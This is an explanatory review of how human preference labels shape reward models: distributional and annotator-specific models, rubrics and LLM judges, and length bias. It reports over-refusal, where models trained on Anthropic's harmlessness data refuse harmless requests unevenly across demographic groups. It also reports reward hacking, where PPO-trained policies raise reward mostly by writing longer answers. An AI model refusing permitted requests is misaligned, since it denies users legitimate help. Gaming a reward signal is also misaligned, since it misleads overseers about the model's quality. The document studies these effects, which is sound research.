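Distributional reward models try to separate these situations by giving each answer a range of possible scores. In the simplest version, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer. The probability that A beats B is

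Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If A's mean is one point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, A should win about 92% of comparisons. If both are 2, it should win only 64%. Another version divides the scale into steps and gives each step a probability, so it can represent two separate camps.

The spread is meant to capture disagreement between people and other hidden context, and would remain even with unlimited data. These models can learn from one anonymous label per pair, but Zhang and colleagues got better results by also using ties and the strength of each preference, and by fitting the full mix of labels from several annotators. Their version treats a score difference below 0.5 as a tie, a difference from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. They also built a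 version for HelpSteer2 that predicts how many annotators will give an answer each rating from 1 to 5. An answer likely to get both 1s and 5s counts as divisive.

To compare these models, they measured how well each one identified pairs with strongly divided preferences, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair with agreement. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For ordinary reward models, they treated a small score gap as a sign of division.

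The ordinary Bradley–Terry models did slightly worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.458 on MultiPref (trained on majority labels) and 0.489 on HelpSteer2 (trained on individual labels). The best distributional models reached 0.615 and 0.648, a gain of about 0.16 on each dataset. On MultiPref, the best distributional model predicted annotators' choices as accurately as the ordinary models (66.4% against 66.3%). On HelpSteer2, the model with the best AUROC was about two points less accurate than the ordinary ones. The original method from Siththaranjan and colleagues was much weaker on MultiPref, with 53.3% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.549.

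An AUROC of 0.615 is still poor, since the detector puts the pair in the wrong order almost four times in ten. The detector can be more useful for finding extreme cases. Zhang and colleagues read the 50 prompts that their rating-based model marked as most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark where an LLM judge grades chat models on real user requests. In 21 of them, some models had complied and others had refused, and the judge favoured the compliant answer every time. Another eight prompts were underspecified. In six of those, a model asked the user for clarification, and the judge preferred another model's answer in five of them.

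### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one dataset

Anthropic's public preference dataset combines two criteria under one label, though researchers know which criterion applied to each pair. It merges the helpfulness and harmlessness choices described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For harmlessness, raters picked the more harmful reply, and the dataset reverses those choices so that every pair has a "chosen" and a "rejected" reply. "Chosen" therefore means more helpful in about 73% of the data and less harmful in the rest.

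Helpfulness and harmlessness often favour opposite replies. Anthropic's reward models trained on only one kind of data scored much worse than chance on the other. Models trained on a mixture did well on both, and larger models handled the mixture better. Weighting the harmlessness data ten times as heavily reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. The researchers suggest that the reward model first identifies the kind of conversation and then applies the matching criterion. If so, pooling does less damage when the annotator's standard can be inferred from the prompt.

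Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a harmful answer past a model's safety training. Each prompt came with one safe answer and one harmful answer. A model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher on 52.4% of prompts, compared with 3.7% for one trained on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. However, the harmlessness model predicted helpfulness choices no better than chance.

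Their distributional models also detected the mixture without data on which criterion applied to each pair. r² is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers, and the rest is attributed to hidden context. It was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the two together. The version with stepped scores gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 for the same three sets of labels, so r² can be compared only between models of the same type, and no single value proves that a dataset mixes standards.

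A developer can use the spread to avoid answers that some annotators would strongly reject, by ranking each answer on a very low point in its range of scores instead of the mean. With the stepped version, this cut the share of prompts on which the harmful answer ranked higher from 32.1% to 13.4%, and accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. The gain came from the cautious ranking, because the distributional models did worse than the ordinary model's 25.1% when answers were ranked by the mean. The experiment tested only reward models and did not train a policy against them.

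A reward model that guesses the criterion from the prompt could learn to treat an innocent question about Muslims as an attack. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the dataset in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* and found that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmlessness part, while "old" and "American" were more common in the helpfulness part. They report that training on the dataset can make models refuse harmless requests, at different rates across demographic groups.

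Even the harmlessness labels contain more than one standard. Anthropic left "harmful" undefined, and some crowdworkers tried to provoke the model with questions about violent crime, while one asked what it would write in alphabet soup. Training counts every pair of replies equally. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the replies that crowdworkers had chosen as less harmful. Only 11.8% refused on safety grounds or explained the problem. In 44.5%, the reply was harmless because the model had failed, such as by producing nonsense or repeating the question, and 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative.

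These choices can be sensible as comparisons, since a nonsensical reply is better than a slur. They become a problem if a developer treats "chosen" as "good". A common DPO recipe, which Chehbouni and colleagues followed in their own experiments, starts by training the model to imitate the chosen replies, including the harmful ones in this dataset.

When developers know the criteria in advance, they can keep them separate. *Safe RLHF* (2023) had annotators rank the same two answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. It then trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings, and balanced the two when training the policy. This requires two judgments for each pair, and annotators can still interpret "helpful" differently.

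### Different values or different readings

Where the standard varies from person to person, developers can train an annotator-specific reward model, which takes the annotator's identity as an extra input. One simple design gives each answer a shared score plus a personal adjustment:

score of A for annotator i = shared score of A + adjustment of A for annotator i

A hierarchical version keeps each annotator's adjustment small until there are enough labels to support a larger one. An annotator with five labels gets a score close to the average, while one with 500 can get a very different score. For the annotators described at the start of this section, the model could learn to raise the scores of long answers for one group and lower them for the other, without either group's preference overriding the other's.

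Fitting an adjustment for each annotator requires an identity code on every label and many labels from each person. The developer must also choose an adjustment for each new user, perhaps by asking for a few comparisons or a stated preference. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier research on reward models for diverse preferences relied on simulated disagreements, in which the researchers decided what people would disagree about and how often. Success in those tests is weak evidence that the methods work with real annotators.

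Ghafouri and colleagues make the more basic objection that personalising may suit annotators with different values, but not those who only read the question differently. An annotator-specific model fits both cases equally well. For example, an annotator who likes short answers might assume that "helpful" in the instructions means thorough, and so keep choosing long ones. The model will learn that she likes long answers. If the company later applies what the model learned about her to similar users, it will give them long answers that neither she nor they wanted. Distributional models have the same weakness, because the spread they estimate can widen for either reason. Siththaranjan and colleagues explicitly count different readings of the instructions as hidden context, and their method treats them like any other source of it.

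Defenders of models that adjust for each rater can reply that a single score also handles both real disagreement and different readings of "helpful" badly, and discards the information needed to tell them apart. If a model identifies two groups that disagree about length, the developer can ask the same people to rejudge some of the disputed pairs under a clearer definition of "helpful", and drop the personal adjustments if the groups then agree. Siththaranjan and colleagues similarly recommend that developers read the answers whose scores have the widest spread before deciding how to handle them.

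This argument supports using the models to find disputed pairs, but only weakly supports personalising directly from the original labels. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that richer statistical models could fit inconsistent labels, but a good fit doesn't show whether to preserve a disagreement, rewrite the question or discard answers from people with no opinion. Asking again also depends on finding the right pairs, and at the AUROCs Zhang and colleagues report, a developer would miss many divided pairs and send back many that annotators had agreed on.

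## Whether explicit rubrics produce a shared standard

The obvious way to fix a vague criterion is to write down what it means. Suppose a developer replaces "choose the more helpful answer" with four rules and tries them on examples from the earlier sections.

| Rule | Disagreement it settles | Disagreement it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Check the main factual claim first. An answer with a wrong conclusion loses. | Whether extra history makes up for a wrong answer about leap years | Annotators who don't check can still pick the wrong answer |
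| If both answers are correct, prefer the shorter one unless the user asked for an explanation. | Whether 53 or 356 words is better for the necklace question | Whether "which is the better gift?" is a request for reasons |
| If the user reports a setback, acknowledge it before giving advice. | Whether an answer about a failed driving test needs any sympathy | Whether one kind sentence is enough |
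| If the request has two plausible readings, prefer the answer that asks which one the user meant. | Whether to guess or ask | How plausible the second reading must be |

One annotator noticed the mistake in the leap-year answer but picked it for its history, and the first rule would change her choice. The rule might not help the annotator who never checked the answer, since he already took "helpful" to mean correct. Even asking annotators directly about errors doesn't fully solve this, because they miss more errors when an answer sounds confident, as a later section explains.

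The rule about length requires annotators to choose the 53-word answer even if they prefer the 356-word one. Their labels will agree more, but only because the developer has decided a matter of taste for them.

Developers usually spell out a criterion by asking for separate ratings of named attributes, writing a checklist for each prompt, or training annotators on worked examples. They often combine these methods.

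### Separate ratings for named attributes

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Annotators rated the two answers to a prompt one after the other, so that a much better answer would get a clearly higher score. If the helpfulness scores were more than two points apart, two extra annotators joined the usual three. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict all five scores. In principle, this lets the model score verbosity separately from quality.

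Agreement was poor at first, with a weighted kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness. The researchers and their vendor, Scale AI, clarified the guidelines for difficult cases, such as how to rate helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. Kappa then rose to 0.706 and reached 0.791 in the final dataset.

Clearer guidelines may have helped, but the researchers and their vendor also removed a lot of disagreement directly. The vendor dropped annotators who often disagreed with others, and the researchers kept only the three ratings of each answer that agreed most. If five people rate an answer 4, 4, 4, 1 and 0, keeping the closest three makes them look unanimous. The researchers then removed about 10% of the samples because annotators still differed too much. Altogether, the final dataset left out about half of all annotations, so the rise in kappa can't measure how far annotators came to share a standard.

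The attributes also overlapped. The table compares their correlations with overall helpfulness in HelpSteer2 and in its predecessor, *HelpSteer* (2023), which used the same five attributes but only one annotator per answer.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
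| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

The correlation between correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer2 is 0.943, so the two scores share about 89% of their variation, and rating both gave developers little more information than rating one. Wang and colleagues suggest that factual accuracy mattered more in this dataset because nearly all the answers were coherent. But the guidelines also counted completeness as part of correctness, which brings its definition close to that of helpfulness. There may also be a halo effect, where annotators who like an answer overall rate it higher on every attribute. Researchers could test for this by having different people rate the two attributes. If the correlation fell by more than ordinary disagreement between raters would explain, a halo effect would be a likely cause.

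Verbosity ratings stayed separate from helpfulness ratings, so annotators could evidently rate the amount of detail without rewarding it. Yet they may have relied on conventions that the guidelines didn't spell out. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with human raters on several rubrics, including HelpSteer2's verbosity scale. The judges came closest to the human scores when a level's description referred to something visible in the text. When the description's meaning seemed to depend on the raters' habits or on what they were comparing the text with, every LLM judge erred in the same direction. Unwritten conventions would explain this pattern, but so would similar training or a shared tendency to avoid top scores.

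### Checklists for individual prompts

A checklist turns the criterion into yes-or-no questions about one prompt, which people may find easier to agree on than points on a scale. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two annotators used the same written rubric to judge 25 model answers. They agreed on 84% of the answers when deciding only whether each counted as "corrected" (kappa 0.68) and on 68% when using five categories (kappa 0.54), but that is a difference of only four answers.

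In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *Diverging Preferences*, tested how much it matters who writes the checklist. They assembled 1,147 pairs with existing human preference labels, choosing hard cases such as pairs where the rejected answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the preferred one. For each prompt, two annotators independently wrote a checklist of 2 to 10 items without seeing the answers, so that the answers couldn't influence their criteria. A senior reviewer then merged the two checklists, keeping items the annotators agreed on and removing subjective or ambiguous ones.

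Two other people judged 100 of the pairs with these checklists and with ones written by Google's Gemini. Gemini judged the pairs under the same conditions. Accuracy here means choosing the answer that the existing label marks as preferred.

| Judge | Human-written checklists | Gemini-written checklists |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0% | 61.0% |
| Gemini | 83.0% | 54.0% |

People scored 92% with human-written checklists and 31 points lower with Gemini's. The 92% suggests that a good checklist can pass a standard from one person to another, but the drop shows that following explicit rules isn't enough if the rules are wrong for the task. The people didn't judge the pairs without a checklist, so the experiment can't show how much the human-written ones improved on a bare instruction. LLM judges were tested without one, and on the full benchmark Gemini 3 Flash scored 56.4% with no checklist,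 58.0% with its own and 85.3% with human-written ones.

One prompt, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", leaves out the interest rate. The human-written checklist required an answer to identify the gap and ask for the rate instead of guessing. The model-written checklist tested the arithmetic and so favoured an answer that assumed 3%. An annotator could apply either checklist consistently, but the two differ over whether to ask or estimate. Some users would probably prefer an estimate with the assumption stated, a preference the benchmark counts as an error.

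Models also differ in what they include in a checklist. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, reports that model-written rubrics are consistent within one model but differ considerably between models. Reading these rubrics doesn't always reveal a problem. For *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three annotators trained in business-school grading wrote their own rubrics and assigned scores before seeing the automated ones. Whenever they checked a model-written rubric, they found it acceptable or mainly acceptable, but the automated scores had a rank correlation of only 0.54 with the human scores.

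Developers can use checklists directly in training by giving each item a weight. Suppose the leap-year checklist gives 5 points for the right conclusion, 3 for the century rule and 2 for staying under three sentences. An answer that meets the first two items but runs long gets 8 points out of 10, or a reward of 0.8. An LLM judge checks the items and replaces a reward model trained on preference labels. Alternatively, the judge can read the weighted checklist and give one overall rating.

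In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on overall ratings from five different judges, all using the same rubrics. They tested the models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model. Changing the judge therefore shifted the score by up to 0.043, about as much as the 0.039 gained from training with the weakest judge. Training with several of the judges also made the model's answers much longer.

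Some of the variation may come from judges not following the rubric. Zhang and colleagues describe a judge that noted that an answer lacked the complete, reusable code the checklist required, but chose it anyway for its better explanation. In another case, both answers met every item, so the judge invented another criterion to break the tie. A human annotator would also have to rely on an implicit standard in that case.

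The wording of the items could also be a problem. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that LLM judges' verdicts could be predicted better than chance from the text of a rubric alone, without the answer. The researchers see this as a reason to check rubric wording. However, some criteria are harder to meet than others, and a program could learn to predict failure on those even if every verdict were fair.

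### Worked examples and training

Worked examples can show annotators where a boundary lies when a definition doesn't. Typically, the designers score a few cases, an annotator scores the same cases without seeing those scores, and they discuss any differences before the main work begins. Lv and colleagues set practice pairs as an entry test of this kind.

Differences in scoring can also reveal faults in the rubric. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of how well models clarify scientific tasks, had an expert annotator score five practice cases. Where the annotator's scores differed from those the designers had agreed on, the designers kept their own scores and reworded the rubric, for instance by tightening the definition of a half mark. The annotator still flagged five of the 80 cases in the main set as ambiguous under the revised rubric. Because the project had only one annotator, it couldn't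 measure whether two people would now agree.

Annotators may need background knowledge that the rubric's designer takes for granted. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues ran workshops with blind and low-vision people in the UK and with residents of two Indian states. Participants discussed what made for an appropriate picture of an object from their own culture, and the researchers turned their views into lists of yes-or-no criteria.

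When non-experts applied these lists, they sometimes departed from what the designer had meant. For example, one criterion required the body of a guide cane to have white sections but didn't say how much of it must be white, which someone unfamiliar with guide canes would struggle to judge. For the main results, the researchers had each workshop's leader apply the rubric, which kept the standard consistent but relied on unwritten knowledge. The study concerned pictures, so it doesn't show how often such differences arise with text, but terms such as "complete" or "appropriate for a beginner" could easily cause the same problem.

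### Agreement is not enough

Measurement researchers distinguish reliability from validity. A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results, for example when different raters give the same score, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Always choosing the longer answer, for instance, is a reliable way to compare answers but not a valid test of their accuracy.

A rubric can favour qualities that are easy to specify. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three undergraduates studying Korean language and literature scored six student essays and 24 LLM essays on a 100-point rubric. The LLM essays got higher totals on average, mainly because of their organisation and formal features. Student essays had the highest or joint-highest averages for creativity and natural phrasing, but the raters agreed only weakly on those scores. Dropping the disputed items might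 make the scores more reliable, but it would also remove the qualities on which the student essays did best.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested whether making a rubric clearer to LLM judges also brings their scores closer to human scores. The researchers took rubrics and human scores from three existing benchmarks and split the rubrics into 75 smaller criteria. Five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google marked practice items as passing or failing each criterion. For each quality, such as coherence or relevance, the researchers then selected up to half of its criteria, with a maximum of five, choosing those the judges disagreed about most.

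Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrote each selected criterion once. The researchers gave it the items the judges had disagreed on and the judges' reasons. Where possible, they added examples that all five judges had unanimously passed or failed. They used no human scores in the rewriting. As a control, the same model rewrote an equal number of randomly chosen criteria from the rest of the rubric. The judges then scored new items with the original and edited rubrics.

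| Benchmark | Change in agreement among judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news summaries) | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | −0.012 | −0.023 |
| USR (dialogue) | +0.027 | +0.005 |

The first column of results uses Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement for any number of raters. The second uses a different statistic for each benchmark, so the sizes of those changes can't be compared across benchmarks. Only the SummEval gain among judges, from an alpha of 0.577 to 0.646, met the threshold set in advance, which was an increase of at least 0.05 with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The random edits left alpha at 0.572, so disagreement between judges did help locate unclear criteria.

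But the judges' agreement with the experts on SummEval did not improve. On all three benchmarks, the judges matched people slightly better after the random edits than after the targeted ones, though every difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Suppose "relevant" can mean either that a summary covers the main event or that it leaves out minor details, and the two readings give the same verdict on 60% of summaries. The experts use the first reading, and the judges are evenly split. Half the judges therefore match the experts on every summary and the other half match them on 60%, for an average of 80%. The editor then rewrites the criterion so that it has only one reading, and all the judges agree. They now match the experts on 100% of summaries if the editor chose the experts' reading, and on 60% if it chose the other. If the editor picks the experts' reading half the time over many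 such criteria, the average stays at 80%.

Han and Kim give a similar explanation, that their procedure had no information about how the annotators had interpreted the criteria. They recommend using disagreement to find unclear criteria, then consulting the original instructions or a small set of human labels to decide what those criteria should mean.

The study's results don't rule out a small improvement in agreement with people. The 95% interval for SummEval runs from −0.037 to +0.021, and the HealthBench edits affected only 15% of the test items. Three of the five judges were Claude models, like the editor, so they may have been especially likely to interpret its wording in the same way. The study also tested only LLM judges, and human annotators might respond differently to the rewritten rubrics.

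Calibrating an LLM judge on human scores can bring its scores closer to those of human raters. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, converted rubrics into fixed checklists and made an LLM judge cite evidence from the text. They then used 200 human-scored examples to map the checklist results to human scores. On one set of student essays, this raised GPT-4o's weighted kappa with human scores from 0.44 to 0.71. The method did best in most tests, but not when Llama models judged summaries. Control experiments suggest the human-scored examples don't explain the whole gain. A judge calibrated this way also learns the raters' faults, so if they rewarded length, it will too.

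### Who decides what the criterion means

Someone still has to choose between competing meanings, and Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) object to leaving that choice to a model. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* uses "ambiguity collapse" for cases where an LLM settles on one of a term's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the debate through which people would normally decide.

A rating criterion can be both ambiguous and vague. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and a rubric can specify which. But "emotional harm" is still vague, because no definition specifies exactly how upsetting a reply must be to count. An LLM judge that rules on a borderline reply is therefore making a value judgment, even if it seems to be simply applying the rule.

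More agreement between judges wouldn't answer this objection. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which several LLM judges applied principles from Anthropic's constitution for its models and disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what benefits humanity. Other researchers had treated such disagreement as a fault to fix by tightening the rules. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that it reflects reasonable moral differences, and that agreement among the judges would only have made the choice between those moral views harder to see.

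Human authors make such choices too. The savings checklist, for example, required a question instead of an estimate. Annotators' backgrounds also affect ratings. *HelpSteer* warns that its ratings probably reflect what people in the United States consider helpful, since all its annotators lived there.

The main argument for writing a rubric anyway is that leaving the criterion vague doesn't avoid choosing a standard. Pooling the labels favours whatever most annotators like, although nobody chose that as the standard. People can at least read and challenge a written rule. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to pick one meaning to be useful. They point out that courts and medical bodies also settle disputed terms, but do so under their own names, give reasons and allow appeals.

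Johnson and colleagues were open about the choices in their rubrics. Participants disagreed about whether a picture of a guide cane with red reflective tape was appropriate, so the researchers left tape out of the rubric, which they acknowledge was also a value judgment. But omitting disputed criteria leaves raters without guidance on some questions that participants cared about, and participants had disagreed about 33% of the workshop images.

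A developer could publish the rubric for its preference labels, mark which rules are its own policy choices, and keep the original votes on disputed pairs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation system that checks each case against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the case to the people who write the policy. This can catch unclear wording, but not a controversial rule that is clear in every paraphrase.

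Chalkidis found that developers of commercial models rarely publish even their labelling instructions. Without those instructions, outsiders can't tell whether annotators chose long or short answers because they liked them or because a rule required it.

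## Length: from annotators' choices to longer answers

Length is the easiest surface trait to study because a program can count words. Researchers have measured how often people choose the longer of two answers, how closely reward scores correlate with length, and how much longer a model's answers become after RLHF. The preference for longer answers is modest in most sets of labels, but its effect can be large by the end of training.

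### How often the longer answer wins

A simple test is to guess that the longer answer won every comparison and count how often this matches the label. If length had nothing to do with the choices, the guess would be right about half the time. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, ran this test on three datasets. In WebGPT, human annotators compared about 19,600 pairs of long answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and the one with more upvotes counts as preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote a good and a bad answer to each prompt, the bad one for instance after an instruction to be unhelpful. The good answer was labeled as preferred without anyone judging the pair.

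*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites similar figures for PRISM and for Chatbot Arena, the voting website now called Arena. The figures come from Findeis and colleagues (2025), who gave a language model the principle of preferring the longer answer and checked how often its choices matched people's, rather than counting words. The principle applied to over 96% of pairs, so a word count would probably give a similar result.

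| Dataset | What decided the preferred answer | Longer answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human annotators | 55.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Website visitors | 57.1% |
| PRISM | Study participants | 57.7% |
| Stack | Upvotes | 59.6% |
| RLCD | The instruction given to the model | 63.1% |

The skew is smallest in the three datasets where people judged answers from chat models or WebGPT. The RLCD figure reflects how a language model writes when told to be helpful, and isn't evidence of what people like.

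In Anthropic's early data the skew looks even smaller. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found that chosen answers were on average 2.87 words, or 16 characters, longer than rejected ones. Most pairs differed little in length, and a few differed a lot. This average can't be compared directly with the percentages in the table. If the two answers in every pair differed by 40 words, for example, an average difference of 2.87 words would imply that annotators chose the longer one about 54% of the time. The dataset also mixes helpfulness and harmlessness labels, which may favour different lengths. Length did help predict the choices, since giving the best reward model each answer's length raised its accuracy from 72% to 75%, though a toxicity score helped more (78%).

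The preference for longer answers may weaken when the difference in length is large. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation study, people slightly preferred longer answers, a little more so than LLM judges did. This preference grew with the difference in length but weakened once the difference passed 100 words. The researchers suspect that some of the longest answers contained gibberish because the models wrote less well in the languages studied.

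Researchers have known about the problem since the first RLHF work on summaries. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) found that their models' summaries grew longer during training, and then compared summaries while controlling for length. Lamparth and colleagues report that this control reduced the models' advantage with human raters. The result is hard to interpret because a longer summary can cover more of the original, so controlling for length removes some of the credit for better coverage along with any unearned credit for length.

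### Making the weaker answer longer

All these figures are correlations, and better answers may tend to be longer. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to a causal test by changing the length of one answer and asking the same people to choose again.

Practising lawyers in the United States compared legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three levels of quality, which the researchers produced with different prompts. The longer document was the better one in 99.3% of comparisons, while the lawyers chose the better one in 66.9%. They picked the shorter document about a third of the time, so they weren't choosing by length alone.

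Twelve of the lawyers then returned to pairs they had already judged. The better document stayed the same, but the model wrote a new version of the weaker one, which was now longer than the better document by about as much as it had been shorter. If the better document had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version would have about 2,000. Over 300 comparisons, the rate at which the lawyers preferred the better document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

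Yang and colleagues split the original preference into a part that goes with length, L, and a remainder, Q. They assumed that reversing which document was longer reversed L and left Q alone:

before = 50% + Q + L
after = 50% + Q − L

Solving the two equations gives 13.3 percentage points for L and 7.0 for Q, so about two thirds of the lawyers' original lean towards the better document was associated with length. This split is very uncertain, as the 95% interval for the remaining share runs from 6% to 57%. The split also can't show that the lawyers were biased, because the new version may have contained more useful analysis, and writing to a word target may have changed its quality in other ways.

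In the original comparisons, the size of the length gap made little difference. The lawyers chose the better document 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps and 65.7% of the time in the quarter with the largest. They may have noticed which document was longer but cared little about how much longer it was.

These results also complicate the study's main finding that direct comparisons recovered the intended order of quality better than rubric scores did (66.9% against 54.2%). With length balanced, the estimated rate for comparisons is 57.0%, so much of their advantage over rubrics may come from the link between length and quality in these documents. However, this estimate uses only a subset of pairs, and the researchers did not adjust the rubric scores in the same way.

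### Why annotators might favour length

The most charitable explanation is that longer answers contain more of what people want. Length can also signal effort or knowledge, as it often does in a school essay. Longer answers are also harder to check, so annotators may judge them partly by appearance, as one did with the leap-year pair.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) propose in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that a judge's opinion of an answer depends on the answer's information mass and desirability. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they estimate with conditional entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the text is given the prompt. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language.

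GPT-4 answered the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chat models, under different instructions, then compared each new answer with its ordinary one. Repeating the same answer three times tripled the length without adding information, and the win rate fell below 50%. Answers that were illogical, biased, toxic or full of loosely related detail also lost, although their information mass was close to that of the ordinary answers. When the instructions asked only for more or less detail, detailed answers beat ordinary ones and concise answers lost. A prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70%.

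So the judge did not reward length itself, at least when the padding was obvious. But the judge was GPT-4, so these tests can't show why people prefer longer answers. People get tired and have limited time, while a model processes every word of both answers. In one example from Hu and colleagues, GPT-4 chose a long discussion of whether a tweet was offensive, while people chose a shorter one. Conditional entropy is also an imperfect measure of useful information, because a long list of invented details is hard to predict too.

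The explanations predict different behavior from human annotators. If people prefer longer answers for the information, the preference should disappear when the extra text only repeats what the answer has already said. If they are avoiding the work of checking, it should weaken when they have more time or when somebody has already marked the errors. Logs of reading time and mouse movements could help show whether an annotator reached the end of the longer answer before choosing it. But a quick choice would be ambiguous, since the annotator may have skimmed or one answer may have been obviously better.

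Some of the preference for longer answers is probably legitimate. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a way to remove length bias, acknowledges that human preferences may depend on length. Users sometimes ask for detail, and a full explanation with evidence often deserves a better rating than a brief, vague one.

People also differ in how long they want answers to be. A 57% preference for longer answers could mean that everyone chooses the longer one 57% of the time, or that 57% of people always choose it and the rest never do. The disputes over verbosity in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 suggest that the truth is somewhere in between. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found stable differences between PRISM users in the features they rewarded. Users' stated preferences about length helped predict how much weight length had in their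 choices. But estimates for individuals based on short histories were unreliable, and personal information improved predictions of their rankings only slightly on average. Developers who want to match each user's preferred length may do better to ask than to infer it from a few choices.

### From a small skew to a strong correlation

Reward models' scores can track length much more closely than the labels they were trained on. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on each of their datasets, generated eight answers to each prompt and measured the correlation between length and score within each set of eight. The average correlation was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. On WebGPT, annotators had chosen the longer answer only 55.7% of the time.

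This is less contradictory than it looks, because the correlation between score and length depends on what else the reward model has learned. Suppose an answer's score is 0.2 times its length plus 0.2 times everything else about it, with the two uncorrelated and measured on the same scale. The correlation is then 0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.71. If the reward model were better at recognising other qualities and gave them a weight of 1, the correlation would fall to about 0.20, although length would add as much to the score as before. The WebGPT reward model predicted only 61.5% of choices correctly, so it had probably learned little besides length.

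Singhal and colleagues traced the problem by tracking the reward models' predictions during training. On most pairs, the two answers' scores stayed close together, so the models had apparently learned little from them. The models became confident mostly on pairs where the annotator had chosen the longer answer. When they were confidently wrong, it was usually because the annotator had chosen the shorter one. A reward model may therefore learn to use length from a fairly small number of easy pairs, and learn almost nothing from the harder ones.

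Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found weaker correlations on Anthropic's data in *Loose lips sink ships*. They built reward models from three language models, and the Pearson correlation between score and length was 0.39 with BLOOMZ, 0.28 with LLaMA and 0.18 with Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. All three reward models were trained on the same labels, so the labels alone don't determine how strongly a reward model relies on length. These correlations aren't directly comparable with those above, which measure differences between answers to the same prompt.

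Newer reward models still tend to give longer answers higher scores. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, between score and length for several models on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark. The correlation was 0.37 for an 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. Two Skywork models of the same size had correlations of 0.27 and 0.30, despite efforts to train length bias out of them. Even an ideal reward model would show some correlation if the better answers in the benchmark were also longer, so these figures don't measure how much of the correlation is error.

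### How much of the reward comes from writing more

A correlation in the reward model matters most when a policy exploits it. To test this, Singhal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that could already follow instructions against each of their three reward models. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF at the time, and measured length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

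Answers became longer in all three settings and scored higher. To find out how much of the gain came from length, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each bin. Suppose short answers score 0 before training and 0.1 after it, while long ones go from 1 to 1.1. If the share of long answers rises from 20% to 80%, the average score rises from 0.2 to 0.9. Only 0.1 of the 0.7 gain comes from better scores at a given length, and the rest comes from writing more long answers.

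| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain within length bins | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of gain within bins | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

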